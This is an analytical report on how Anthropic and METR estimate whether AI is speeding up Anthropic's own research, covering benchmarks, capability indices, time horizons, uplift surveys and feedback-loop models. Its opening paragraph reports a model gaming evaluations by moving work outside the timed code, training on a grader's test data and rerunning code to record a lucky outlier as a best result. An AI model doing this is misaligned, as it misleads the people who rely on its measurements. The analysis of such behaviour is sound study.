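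A numerical target also encourages cheating. On the training task, Mythos Preview found a function that ran outside the timed part of the program and moved the computation there. On a forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded these attempts from the scores, but it saw similar behaviour in everyday work. After optimizing a piece of code for a user, the model ran about 160 further experiments, most of which repeated identical code to get a lucky measurement. The typical time was about 7.58 microseconds, and the model recorded an outlier of 7.473 as a new best. This could raise the score on a benchmark that keeps the best result, but it would mislead a colleague who relied on the measurement.

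An external tester gave Mythos Preview a task closer to research, an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution depended on five key insights. The model rediscovered four of them, while Opus 4.6 had found two. The tester estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to devise, implement and test those four. But the problem was well defined and gave fast, clear feedback, so it may have been unusually easy for an AI to automate.

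### CoBench

Anthropic has since built a benchmark, CoBench, from problems its engineers had. The model being tested gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents from a past date and has to identify the root cause of one of these problems. A second model compares its answer with the cause the engineers eventually found, which isn't in the snapshot.

Anthropic expects that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85% on the benchmark, and perhaps much more. A score of 60% is therefore evidence that a model cannot replace them, but a score of 90% would not prove that it can. The benchmark tests whether a model can diagnose a problem, not whether it can fix the problem or choose a worthwhile project, and it includes only problems that people managed to solve.

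In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz gives scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased system that Anthropic calls Model 2. He adds that Anthropic had filtered out the problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably, so the scores are not shares of all the problems engineers face. For example, if Mythos Preview reliably solved 40 of 100 problems, Anthropic would test it only on the other 60. A score of 54.8% would then mean it solved about 33 of those, or 73 of the 100 altogether.

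A large difference in benchmark scores can make only a small difference to uplift. Suppose an engineer spends 10 of her 40 working hours diagnosing problems like those in CoBench, and can tell at once whether the model's diagnosis is right. A model that solves 54.8% of them saves her about 5.5 hours, an uplift of 1.16x. One that solves 62.8% raises the uplift to 1.19x. If checking the diagnoses takes time, she saves less with either model.

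Benchmark scores sometimes conflict with staff impressions. In September, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Claude Opus 5 on CoBench, although Anthropic's impression was that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggested that the lower score might be an artifact, perhaps because Mythos 5.1 tends to run shorter investigations. That may be right, but by using staff impressions to correct the benchmark, Anthropic made it less useful as an independent check on those impressions.

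### One score from hundreds of benchmarks

Single benchmarks saturate quickly, so Anthropic also combines many of them into a capability index, the AECI, which it adapted from Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index. The AECI draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

The method is item response theory, which test designers use to compare students who sat different exams. It gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale. In a common form of the method, the expected score is

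1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a is 0.2. A model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, one at 160 should score 88%, and one at 170 should score 98%. A model at 180 gets 99.8%, which is hard to distinguish from 98%.

Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's data are too easy for its newest models, so they establish a model's minimum capability better than its maximum. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98 in September, with a 95% confidence interval from 158.20 to 169.00. The interval extends almost twice as far above the estimate as below it.

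### The slope test

Anthropic uses the index to look for acceleration. It plots the scores of its best models over time, picks a breakpoint, fits a straight line to the scores on each side, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 would mean the index has risen twice as fast since the breakpoint. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried a breakpoint at each of the three preceding models and got ratios from 1.86x to 4.3x.

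The range is so wide because one surprising model can change a short line much more than a long one. Imagine a company whose index rises by one point a month. Its last three models came out in months 12, 16 and 20, with scores of 142, 146 and 150. In month 22 it finishes a model that scores 156, four points above the trend. If we simply draw the later line from the breakpoint to the new model, we get these results:

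| Breakpoint | Rise to the new model | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Month 12 | 14 points in 10 months | 1.4x |
| Month 16 | 10 points in 6 months | 1.7x |
| Month 20 | 6 points in 2 months | 3x |

All three rows describe the same four extra points, and they can't show whether the company has sped up permanently. If it has, and the steepest line is right, a model in month 26 should score 168. If the jump happened only once and progress has returned to one point a month, that model should score 160.

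Anthropic tested how stable its ratio was by removing groups of benchmarks and models, and by refitting the index as it would have looked at earlier release dates. Anthropic was most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

By September, Anthropic had later models to compare with Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 was above the old trend line by about as much as other recent models of its class, and Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview's jump was probably a one-time event that shifted the line upward. The scores fit this explanation but hardly prove it. Mythos 5.1 scored 2.5 points more than Mythos 5, which was less than three months older. Mowshowitz treats 1.5 points as about a month of progress, so over that gap the usual pace would have added about four points and a doubled pace about eight. The interval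 for Mythos 5.1 alone spans almost 11 points. Some of the error cancels when two models are scored on the same tests, but a comparison over such a short period is still weak evidence about the pace.

### A steady slope can hide AI's help

When Anthropic introduced the slope test, it argued that the test could at least rule out acceleration by AI. If capabilities had not accelerated, the company could be reasonably sure that AI had not accelerated them. This reasoning holds only if progress would otherwise have continued at the same rate.

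Research may get harder as the easy improvements run out. Suppose that without AI a company would have gained 15 points a year at first but would gain only 10 now, and that AI makes its progress 1.5 times as fast. The index still rises by 15 points a year and the slope ratio is 1, although the company would slow down by a third if it lost its models. Anthropic described something similar in the September card when it called the use of recent models a key factor in maintaining its current rate of progress. The slope test can't detect this kind of help because it compares the present with the past, but a survey that asks for a comparison with no AI could.

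The method is also slow. Anthropic warned in September that it would have trouble measuring very recent acceleration, and ten weeks later declared that it had met its automated-research threshold.

### Which model does the slope implicate?

A model's index score depends on research done before the model existed. Anthropic therefore argued that if AI had helped cause the steeper slope up to Mythos Preview, the help came from earlier models. Any speedup from Mythos Preview itself would show only in its successors' scores.

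Greenblatt thinks this reasoning is backward. If weaker models had already sped up research a great deal, a stronger one should speed it up even more. For example, if the models of late 2025 had doubled the pace, Anthropic would need a special reason to believe that Mythos Preview, which is better at almost everything, would speed it up by less than that.

The slope doesn't measure the new model's contribution, as Anthropic says, so it is a delayed measurement. That gives no reason to expect the new model to help less. The reassuring conclusion depends on a separate claim, based on staff interviews, that people made the important advances without significant AI help. If that claim is correct, the slope can't be attributed to any model. Greenblatt considered the flaw minor to moderate. It may matter more for future models, because interviews will be harder to interpret once every researcher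 uses AI for most of the day.

### Time horizons and their ceiling

METR measures capability in units of human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that the model is predicted to complete with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR runs each model about eight times on every task, times people on the tasks, and fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

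p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time people need, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of only four hours. A user who needs reliable work would care more about the four.

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) updated the measure, raising the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31 and re-estimating the horizons of 14 models. It put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, though a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

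The longer tasks were soon not enough. In May, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate a 50% horizon, METR needs tasks long enough that the model fails more often than it succeeds. Without enough of them, the result depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. METR does not appear to have published a reliable horizon for any stronger Anthropic model since, so the measure does not seem to cover the company's internal models.

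Even a precise horizon would not be enough to work out uplift. AI slowed developers down in METR's early-2025 trial, even though one of the models they mostly used, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of an hour. That figure alone would have suggested a useful assistant.

Part of the discrepancy may come from how benchmarks score code. METR (2025) compared automatic test results with its own judgement of whether an agent's code was ready to merge into a project. It checked for missing or incorrect core functions, which automatic tests are designed to catch, and for faults that can remain in code that passes, such as inadequate tests, missing documentation and formatting errors. A benchmark counts code that passes as a success, even if a person then spends an hour repairing it.

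### Projecting uplift along a trend

Analysts can estimate the uplift from an internal model without asking its users by extrapolating from public models. They take the uplift that people report for two or three of these models, compare it with the models' scores on a capability index, and extend the trend to the internal model's score.

Suppose one released model scores 150 and gives an uplift of 1.2x, and a later one scores 155 and gives 1.4x. The gain above 1x has doubled in five points. It might keep growing by 0.2 every five points, or it might keep doubling.

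| Internal model's score | If the gain grows by equal amounts | If the gain keeps doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 156 | 1.44x | 1.46x |
| 163 | 1.72x | 2.21x |

Both patterns fit the released models perfectly, and the choice between them hardly matters when projecting one point further. At eight points, one pattern predicts a useful tool and the other predicts one that more than doubles productivity. Extrapolation also magnifies any error in the reported uplift, so if survey answers are inflated, the projection will be too.

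This problem was one reason Greenblatt complained about the Mythos Preview survey, because he regarded the model as much better than anything the public could use. According to R&D World, Mythos Preview scores 158.3 on Anthropic's index, compared with 154.1 for Opus 4.7 and 155.5 for Opus 4.8, both of which Anthropic released. The gap of about three points between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 seems manageable, but the Opus 4.8 score comes from a subset of only 11 results.

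Projections from a general capability index can also miss gains in how useful a model is inside a lab, as Anthropic's Model 2 shows. Anthropic revealed in August that it had this model, which is more capable than Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). Mowshowitz notes that it was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on the AECI, so a projection from the index would predict almost no additional uplift. However, it scored 12.5 percentage points higher on CoBench, and Anthropic found it noticeably better for internal work. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for its own use and didn't bother to give it a full range of general skills. If companies train models specifically to do AI research, outsiders will be less and less able to judge from general indices how much those models help.

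### What public use can reveal

Once a model is released, outsiders can check estimates that were based on earlier models. Independent researchers can run new benchmarks, survey users at many companies or conduct a trial, and millions of people can notice what the model does well or badly. With an unreleased model, outsiders have only the access the developer grants. METR found Mythos 5.1 particularly impressive at a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model quickly. According to Anthropic, METR also thought it plausible that the company had optimized the model's training for similar tasks. Anyone can test a public model on a different task to see whether the advantage disappears.

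METR agreed with Anthropic about Opus 4.6 partly because months of public use had produced no alarming reports. Without outside evidence, METR would have asked Anthropic for much more information and might have rated some of its objections as critical. METR also said its conclusion did not cover Mythos Preview, which had no comparable public record.

The absence of public reports that a model can automate research is stronger evidence that it can't when people would have been likely to speak up. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model can automate some field of research, and that if it could, there would be an 80% chance of a credible public report within three months. After three months without one, the probability that the model can automate the field falls to about 2%. For an internal model, the chance of a public report might be only 10%, and the same silence would lower the probability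 only to 9%.

Public use is less informative about AI research inside the labs, even when the model is public. Outside users don't have Anthropic's code, computing power or private tools, and a better scaffold made a large difference on the kernel task. A released model could therefore speed up Anthropic's research considerably without most users noticing anything unusual. METR suggested that Anthropic also report figures that might reveal acceleration earlier, such as changes in algorithmic efficiency and its spending on various research inputs.

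## From individual uplift to the pace of AI progress

Even if every researcher at a company truthfully reports a 4x uplift, the company's models won't improve four times as fast, because AI research needs computing power as well as people. A team that had enough computing power for 20 training experiments per month before it used AI may still be able to run only about 20 now, no matter how quickly it writes the code. It can choose the 20 more carefully and learn more from each, but that is probably worth less than running 80.

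AI also doesn't shorten the wait for training runs or other people's decisions. These waits limit how much it can speed up a whole project, just as the unaided half of a researcher's week limits how much time faster coding can save. Part of each new model's improvement comes from training it with more computing power than the last one, which the company would have done even without AI's help.

### Greenblatt's conversion

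In his April criticism of Anthropic's 4x poll, Greenblatt included a formula for converting serial labor acceleration into a progress multiplier. He starts from a simple case. If everyone at the company worked X times as fast and also had X times as much computing power for experiments, research would go X times as fast. To cover cases where only one of the two grows, he uses

R = L^0.55 × C^0.45

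L is the serial labor acceleration, C is the factor by which computing power for experiments grows, and R is the factor by which research speeds up. Research here means finding better algorithms, not training larger models. Doubling only staff speed makes research 1.46 times as fast (2^0.55). Doubling only computing power makes it 1.37 times as fast, and doubling both makes it twice as fast.

With 4x labor and unchanged computing power, research goes 4^0.55, or about 2.15x, as fast. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the other third to larger training runs, which he assumes continue to grow at their old rate. The progress multiplier P is therefore

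P = 2/3 × R + 1/3

which he rounds to 1.75x in this case. To double overall progress, R has to reach 2.5, since two thirds of 2.5 plus one third is 2. That takes a labor acceleration of 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3x.

The exponents are Greenblatt's best guesses. He also finds it somewhat plausible that the exponent is 0.3 for labor and 0.7 for computing power, or the reverse, and warns that the choice changes the result a lot.

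| Labor exponent | Research progress with 4x labor | Overall progress with 4x labor | Labor acceleration needed for 2x overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5x | 1.3x | 21x |
| 0.55 | 2.15x | 1.75x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.6x | 2.1x | 3.7x |

So a company could know its labor acceleration exactly and still not know whether AI had doubled its pace of progress, because 4x labor falls well short of a doubling with one plausible exponent and slightly exceeds it with another. The share of progress that comes from larger training runs matters less. If that share were half instead of a third, 4x labor would make overall progress 1.6x as fast, and a doubling would take 7.4x labor.

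### If computing power is a hard limit

The formula assumes that making staff faster always speeds up research, though each further increase helps less. This is plausible if researchers with time to spare can find smaller experiments that answer the same question. But at some point they may run out of smaller experiments that work and need a large test for every idea. Anthropic leaned towards this second view in the Mythos Preview card, stressing that promising ideas need testing at scale.

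Economists model this with the elasticity of substitution σ, which Kwa also used for code and other research work. A σ of 1 gives Greenblatt's formula. With a σ of 0.5 and the same weights, labor and computing power are complements, and the formula for research becomes

R = 1 / (0.55/L + 0.45)

Now 4x labor speeds up research by 1.7x and overall progress by about 1.5x, not far below Greenblatt's result. The difference is much larger at high values of L. Even infinitely fast staff would speed up research by only 2.2x and overall progress by only 1.8x.

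Greenblatt thinks his own formula is closer to the truth, at least for increases of less than thirtyfold. No company has yet had a workforce 30 times as fast with the same computing power, so there is little direct evidence about what would happen.

### How much uplift would double the pace?

Published answers to this question range from 3.5x to about 40x.

| Source | What doubles | Uplift needed |
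|---|---|---|
| Kwa | Research progress alone | 3.5x |
| Greenblatt | Overall AI progress | 5.3x |
| AI Futures Project, according to Greenblatt | Overall AI progress | about 8x |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Overall AI progress | about 40x |

Kwa and Greenblatt agree on the mathematics. Kwa used Greenblatt's exponents but left out larger training runs, so he needed the research speedup R to reach only 2, which requires a labor uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5x. By the same formula, the 2.83x uplift he derived from Anthropic's code output speeds up research by 1.77x. With larger training runs included, a 3.5x labor uplift speeds up overall progress by 1.67x, and a 2.83x uplift speeds it up by about 1.5x.

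Kwa compares his 3.5x with the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Greenblatt's 5.3x is the better comparison, because the threshold concerns overall capabilities, and larger training runs contribute to those.

The AI Futures Project forecasts AI development. Greenblatt describes his formula as a simplified version of its model with somewhat different constants. The gap between 5.3x and 8x is small given how uncertain the constants are. Lowering the labor exponent in Greenblatt's formula from 0.55 to 0.44 would alone produce a gap that large.

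### Anthropic's tenfold gap

In the April card, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress "would require uplift roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe." The uplift in its staff poll was 4x, so this implies that doubling progress would require about 40x.

Anthropic wrote that it had combined the 4x with its best estimates of the "elasticity" of progress to researcher output, but it didn't give a value. If overall progress grows as a fixed power of uplift, the claim implies one:

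40^e = 2, so e = ln 2 / ln 40 ≈ 0.19

With that exponent, a 4x uplift speeds up overall progress by 4^0.19, or 1.3x. Treating larger training runs separately, as Greenblatt does, raises the exponent to 0.25 but still gives about 1.3x.

Greenblatt was very sceptical. With his preferred exponent, 40x labor would speed up overall progress more than fivefold. Even with the lowest exponent he considers plausible, 40x labor would speed up progress 2.3x, and 21x labor would be enough to double its pace.

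A hard limit on computing power could also explain the claim. With σ at about 0.55 and Greenblatt's weights, 40x labor doubles the pace of progress and 4x labor raises it 1.5x. Anthropic's statement is therefore compatible with a present speedup of 1.3x or 1.5x, depending on the formula behind it. Anthropic does not appear to have published that formula since.

Alternatively, the 4x may never have been a serial labor acceleration. Greenblatt suggested that Anthropic might expect progress to double when its loosely defined survey figure reaches 40x, which he would accept if the company explained it. His own guess for the serial acceleration in April was 1.55x. If he was right, and the true acceleration keeps growing as the same power of the reported one, a survey answer of 40x would correspond to only about 3.2x, and overall progress would speed up by 1.6x. On these assumptions, 40x no longer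 looks absurdly high as a requirement for doubling the pace of progress, and might even be too low.

The disagreement over the survey question is therefore hard to separate from the one over converting individual uplift into a pace of progress. A company that reports a large uplift and a low elasticity may estimate the same pace as a critic who assumes a small uplift and a high elasticity. But the two would expect different gains from the next improvement in AI.

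### Growing inputs, harder problems and feedback

Greenblatt's formula describes the pace at one moment. Over several years, the company also gets more computing power, and the easiest improvements run out.

Kwa points out that computing power has been tripling every year. With an exponent of 0.45, that alone raises research input by 3^0.45, or 1.6x, each year. If computing power grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5x, the combined effect would be 8^0.45 × 2, or 5.1x, with AI accounting for only the factor of 2. Kwa finds this alarming because research could go five times as fast without crossing a threshold that counts only AI's contribution.

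But 5.1x as much research input does not necessarily make progress 5.1 times as fast. Computing power was growing in earlier years too, and some of that growth may have gone into keeping progress steady as problems got harder. Anthropic expects such diminishing returns and cites them as one reason that doubling the pace of progress would take far more than doubling headcount.

People worry most about a feedback loop in which better AI does more research and the research produces still better AI. Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly research effort grows compared with the difficulty of the research.

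Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling the efficiency of AI software lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, it takes 75% as long. A first doubling that takes 12 months is followed by one that takes 9 months and another that takes just under 7. If each doubling takes 2.5 times as much work as the last, the doublings slow down, from 12 months to 15 and then almost 19.

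Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown, and finds that software has probably improved faster. In its model, this means that once AI fully automates AI development, the feedback from AI improving AI can overcome diminishing returns to research. AI systems could then become dramatically better within months, even with fixed computing power.

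The shortage of computing power could reverse this conclusion. Doubling the number of AI researchers, as in the example, multiplies research speed by only 1.46 under Greenblatt's exponent if computing power for experiments stays the same. If the next improvement takes 1.5 times as much work, progress slows slightly. But more efficient software might reduce the computing power that experiments need, which would relieve the shortage. The loop also requires AI that can do all the research, and in the autumn Anthropic's staff were still using AI mainly as an assistant.

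### Anthropic's finding in August

By August 2026, Anthropic had moved closer to saying that AI had doubled the pace of its research. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) says the company reported signs of acceleration in automated research in that month's Risk Report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

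According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which read the private version, calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of the company's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

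The estimate was so close to the threshold, and so uncertain, that "not yet by a factor of 2" sounds much more reassuring than the evidence was. The answer also depends on what counts as research. If the 1.97x figure covers only algorithms, Greenblatt's split would reduce it to about 1.65x overall.

Even so, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low. A doubling need not be a catastrophe, partly because Anthropic intends its threshold as an early warning. Mowshowitz quotes the company describing the danger as an increase in effective scale of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. In the example from Anthropic's policy, effective scale normally grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would take about three years, and a ten-billionfold increase more than ten.

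The public estimates kept rising over the autumn, though they don't form a consistent series. In its September 1 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still saw no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. Mowshowitz reports that the card for Claude Opus 5.5, later that month, gave a speedup of at least 1.5x, and the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7x. The "at least 1.5x" figure is consistent with August's estimate of just below 2x and doesn't show any change from it.

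### METR's estimate in November

In its November 5 assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was around twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. The estimate relied partly on the AECI, Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x).

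Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher than the 1.7x in the Haiku card because METR had included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Public models alone would have shown less acceleration.

The confidence interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1x to 2.9x. Including models from all developers gave 1.4x. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

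METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the gain in general ability, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow baseline would make the acceleration look larger. But AI was already helping in that period. Anthropic's staff reported 1.5x in August 2025, which is a progress multiplier of 1.17x under Greenblatt's formula. The present speedup compared with no AI could therefore be larger than METR's ratio.

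METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speedup, and thought that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025.

### Does a 12x answer fit a doubled pace?

Anthropic's staff gave much higher uplift figures in October than in March. In informal Slack polls, those who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express reports this figure as the average and says it was twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports it as the upper end.

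Running Greenblatt's formula backwards makes the answers comparable with METR's estimate. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes overall progress about 1.8 times as fast. For that to happen, research has to go 2.2 times as fast.

| Labor exponent | Serial labor acceleration that gives 1.8x overall | Overall progress if 12x is correct |
|---|---|---|
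| 0.3 | 14x | 1.7x |
| 0.55 | 4.2x | 2.9x |
| 0.7 | 3.1x | 4.1x |

So the staff could be roughly right if computing power severely limits research, or they could be overestimating their uplift about threefold if it doesn't. The pace of progress can't show which, because every exponent is consistent with it given some error in the survey. Independent evidence about either the exponent or the survey error would help estimate the other. For example, if a controlled trial inside the company found a labor acceleration of 4x, METR's estimate would favour an exponent near Greenblatt's.

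METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because staff had answered with little effort.

The October figures make Anthropic's April claim harder to defend. Reported uplift had tripled since April, short of a tenfold increase, yet METR estimated that the pace of progress had already roughly doubled. With the exponent of 0.19 implied by the April claim, a 12x uplift would speed up progress by only 1.6x. That is still within METR's range, and the two polls may have asked different questions, so the results don't refute the claim. But if 12x and 1.8x are both correct, AI alone would double the pace at an uplift of about 18x, less than half of Anthropic's estimate.

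Other forecasts were also too low. Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team did not expect substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. His formula gives nearly the same range for a serial labor acceleration of 1.4x to 2x. If METR is right about AI's contribution, either the labor acceleration was well above 2x by October, or labor matters more for research than he assumed.

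### What counts as a doubling due to AI

Whether METR's central estimate meets Anthropic's threshold depends on the threshold's exact wording. Under the policy, automation need only plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, so a doubled pace with 80% of the increase due to AI appears to qualify. But the "AI-attributable 2×" in the system cards could mean that AI has to double the pace by itself, in which case 1.8× would fall just short.

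Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote about the assessment as a reader, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic reached the same conclusion in its November 10 filing, although it based this partly on what it expects from future models.

Those expectations depend on whether anything will slow research down. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power over the next 12 months. But it had little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding.

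In the post that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would share its own analysis of the pace of AI progress within weeks. If the company includes the elasticity it used in April and the wording of its October polls, outsiders could at least check whether its uplift figures are compatible with its estimate of overall progress.
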